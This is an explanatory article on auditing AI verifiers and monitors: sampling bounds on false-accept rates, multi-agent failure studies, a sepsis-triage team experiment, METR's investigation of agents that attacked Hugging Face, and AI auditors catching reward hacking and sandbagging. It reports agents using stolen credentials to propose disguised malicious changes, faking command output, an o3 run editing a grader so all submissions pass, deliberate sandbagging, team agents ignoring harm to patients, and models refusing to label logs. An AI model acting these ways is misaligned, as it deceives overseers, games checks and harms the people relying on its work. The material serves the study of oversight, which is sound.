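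A person who grades 100 outputs may judge the first 20 by a different standard from the last 20. A verifier tuned to those grades will learn a mixture of the two standards. Some of the change is an improvement, because people often cannot say what they want until they see examples. The remedy is to grade a first batch, write down the criteria that emerge, and grade the batch again. Two people can also grade the same outputs separately to find criteria that are still unclear.

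### Auditing a verifier by sampling

People cannot check every verdict, but they can estimate how often a verifier accepts wrong work. They collect outputs known to be wrong, run the verifier on them and count how many it accepts. If the true false-accept rate is α and the errors are independent, the chance that the verifier catches all *n* of them is (1 − α)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is

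1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

If a verifier is tested on 300 known errors and accepts none of them, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its false-accept rate, α, is below about 0.99%.

| Known errors tested | False accepts | Upper limit on α (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limit holds only for errors like those in the sample, so the sample should contain real errors from the generator in use, and a new generator requires a new audit. The developer should also avoid using the audit errors to write the verifier's instructions, because an audit of a verifier tuned on those errors will overestimate how well it works.

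Repeated errors on the same problem provide less evidence than the same number of independent errors. Suppose the 300 errors are ten wrong answers to each of 30 problems, and the verifier's verdicts on the same problem have a correlation of 0.53, as Xin found for a program that checked mathematical answers. By the earlier formula for effective votes, the 300 errors provide as much evidence as about 52 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 5.6%.

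Finding the errors takes the most work. If the generator is wrong 5% of the time, someone has to grade about 6,000 outputs to find 300 errors. Grading a random sample of accepted outputs takes less work. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of accepted outputs are wrong.

This second audit measures the pipeline's output, not the verifier's skill. In the earlier example, the generator is wrong 5% of the time and the verifier accepts 20% of wrong outputs, but only 1.1% of accepted work is wrong.

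Both audits also depend on the graders. An error that the graders overlook never enters the set of known errors, and it counts as correct in a sample of accepted work. If the graders and the verifier miss the same kinds of error, the measured rate can be near zero however large the sample is. Grading some outputs by a different method, such as running the code or repeating a measurement, can reveal these errors.

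## What goes wrong in practice when AI systems check one another?

An audit shows how well a verifier judges the work it receives. Records of real runs also show how often agents skip the check and what they do with the verifier's findings.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,642 traces (records of complete runs) from seven multi-agent systems. Six experts read 150 traces and sorted the failures into 14 kinds, a list called MAST. To test the definitions, three annotators labeled the same 15 traces, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.88. A language model then labeled the full set, and its agreement with human labels was 0.77.

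Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2% of the recorded failures and incorrect checks another 9.1%, together about one failure in six. The problem looks larger when counted by run, because a single run can contain several failures. In a reanalysis of the same data, 75.3% of runs had at least one failure and 55.2% had a verification failure, though the verification category also includes runs that stopped too early.

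Many of the systems had verifiers that checked too little. ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, produced a chess program that compiled but did not follow the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a step that checked the program against the task's overall goal, ChatDev's success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points.

A trace can show that nobody checked a result, but it can't show whether a check would have prevented the failure. The true share of incorrect checks may also be higher than 9.1%, because the model that did most of the labeling may have missed the same errors as the verifiers.

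The systems studied for MAST also shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that agents with separate owners and private information fail in other ways too, for instance when an agent never discovers that another has the ability it needs.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two failures in teams of agents estimating probabilities. In one run, the agents criticized one another's views until a correct minority view disappeared. In the other, the last stages of a pipeline gave a confident estimate without checking whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. These are single cases, so they show only that such failures happen.

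### When checking is nobody's job

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested why teams skip checks that a single agent would run. In one task, agents wrote a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the 100-patient test set, which alone would bring the average to about $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed.

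The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model. One copy acted as project manager, dividing the program into eight modules and giving each to a different coder. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models.

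But a more capable model does not always have a larger gap. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

Review did not reliably close the gap, even though a reviewer had to approve every module. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system, but this did not reliably help either. By contrast, in the controlled experiments where a separate critic raised accuracy, the critic judged the whole result and one agent was responsible for fixing it.

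Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, or tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. The agents often stayed within their own module even when they saw a harmful result.

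The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the plain team across all five models. The last column shows the improvement that remains after accounting for the three behaviors.

| Arrangement | More sepsis cases caught (points) | After accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
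| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Three behaviors (testing, noticing problems and trying to fix them) account for 84% of the single agent's advantage, and the remaining 3.9 points are not statistically significant. Accounting for only testing and noticing still left an advantage of 16.8 points, so finding a problem seems to have helped little unless an agent also tried to fix it.

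The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the finished program and could change any file. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible did not work reliably, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. When the manager wrote a safety document before dividing the work, agents did not test more, but they seem to have made more cautious choices within their modules. The lead and the document together were the most reliable arrangement on both tasks, although with Opus 4.6 they closed only part of the gap on the recommender.

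The explanation is less certain than the remedy. On the recommender task, the three behaviors consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The labeling model also saw each run's outcome before it read the transcripts. It had to quote evidence for each label, but the outcome could still have influenced its labels, just as seeing the answer influenced the model that checked mathematical steps. All the agents were Claude models, so teams built from other models may behave differently.

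### A critic that approved one file in 24

A responsible agent also needs findings worth acting on. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) built a system that turns a written request into an input file for simulating underground carbon dioxide storage. Programs check each file before the simulation starts, and the researchers tested whether a critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could find errors that those programs missed.

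They prepared 12 pairs of files. One file in each pair was valid, and the other contradicted an explicit requirement in the request. All 24 passed the program checks. The researchers set pass marks for the critic before the test:

| Measure | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions found | at least 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Valid files approved without edits or human review | at least 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

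The critic sent the other 11 valid files to human review. It also proposed a correction for each faulty file, but only 7 of the 12 corrections passed the program checks. One of those 7 changed an unrelated output setting, which broke another of the researchers' rules. The researchers excluded the critic from their main claims.

The critic approved only one file in 24, so its verdicts carried almost no information. It flagged 100% of the faulty files and 92% of the valid ones, which means a flag multiplies the odds that a file is faulty by only 1.09. Its explanations were more useful than its verdicts, because it correctly identified the contradiction in every faulty file. A report covering only those contradictions would have made the critic look perfect. The sample is small, but even the top of the 95% interval for the share of valid files approved, 35%, is far below the pass mark.

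The project's program checks had the opposite problem during development. One request called for injecting 2 kilograms of gas per second for 1,460 days and then stopping. The generated files set the rate at 5 or 10 kilograms per second and never stopped the injection. They still passed a check that the stored gas equaled the injected gas, because that check only compared the simulation's own numbers with each other. The researchers added checks against the request, along with a program that builds the injection schedule, and five new runs all followed the request.

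An attempted repair also broke a simulation. The system regenerated a whole file to remove some warnings and dropped the event that drove the calculation, so the simulator exited without computing a single time step. Taverniers and colleagues now limit what a repair can change and check that the working parts are still there. With these limits, the model fixed three planted defects with one edit each, though the researchers had chosen defects they expected the system could repair.

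### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

Sending doubtful cases to people works only while people have time to read them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes a case in which they did not. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

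The investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts. These agents often managed several layers of other agents. The investigation used about $400,000 in credits for running models, or roughly $300 per transcript.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators tried to check samples by hand, but short extracts were hard to interpret without context, and the reports often failed to highlight the most important findings. The agents searched all the transcripts for 12 kinds of behavior, but the investigators did not have time to use much of the final analysis for three of them. The investigators had to accept a substantial part of the agents' work without checking it.

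The errors they did catch were varied:

- One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- An early search for deception missed agents that had faked the output of their own commands. A later search for this behavior led to at least 96 successful cases.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real.

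Asking a second agent to review the first one's analysis did not always help. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. An analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When investigators asked another analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

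METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. A second reviewer with the same tendency will not correct the first, just as a panel of nine similar judges counted for only about two votes. GPT-5.6 Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not catch an analysis agent lying, but were not confident they would have noticed.

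### How METR checked its analysts

The strongest checks compared the agents' work with facts they had not produced. For example, the transcripts did not record when each action took place, so the investigators and their agents estimated it from places where the real time appeared in a transcript. They tested the method by hiding a known time and estimating it from the others. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes.

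The known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of the method's accuracy over long stretches without a known time, and the worst error was about nine hours. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, and the method was accurate to within a few minutes on all of them.

They also needed to know whether they had all the relevant transcripts. They picked 100 random messages from a board the attacking agents had used to communicate, and an analysis agent searched for the transcript each message came from. It found the exact action behind 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more, which meant that few transcripts could be missing.

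A failed search is harder to interpret, because the transcript may be missing or the analysis agent may have overlooked it. In an earlier round with fewer transcripts, the investigators traced only 3 of 15 messages about the attack to their writers. A more thorough search by OpenAI traced 6.

No similar test could settle what an agent had intended or whether a summary was too charitable. METR believes that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but people could not have read so much material in the time available. The report is evidence of what can go wrong, but it gives no overall error rate.

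### How often do AI auditors miss misconduct?

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) measured error rates on similar work. They asked five models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to find the misbehavior that human reviewers had labeled in MALT, a collection of agent logs.

The auditors looked for reward hacking and for sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. When set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless logs, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

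Some cases were easy to catch. OpenAI's o3, asked to write a program for a programming contest, edited a function it shared with the grader so that every submission would pass. It described the trick in its reasoning, and every auditor caught it. Most of the sandbagging cases were artificial. Researchers had told a model to sabotage its task and then removed those instructions from its recorded reasoning. Sandbagging that arises without instructions may look different and be harder or easier to catch.

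Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs. Hall and Thompson suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they kept the original one so their results would be comparable with earlier tests. METR's investigators had a similar problem until OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its cybersecurity filters. A capable model therefore can't always serve as a verifier, particularly when the evidence describes hacking or other misconduct.

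The error rates for sandbagging match those of the verifier in the earlier cost examples, so if 1% of logs contain sandbagging, about 86% of the alarms will be false. Catching more of the real cases would produce more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable where nearly every case matters, but very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is.

The estimate works by correcting for the auditor's known errors. If 1% of logs contain sandbagging, it correctly flags 0.80% of all logs and wrongly flags 4.95%, or 5.75% in total. Subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the two flagging rates gives

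(0.0575 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01,

which is the true share. But the result is very sensitive when misbehavior is rare. If the false-alarm rate rose to 6% on new logs without anyone noticing, the auditor would flag 6.74% of them and the same formula would give 2.3%, more than twice the true figure. Someone would have to label a sample of the new logs by hand to discover the change.
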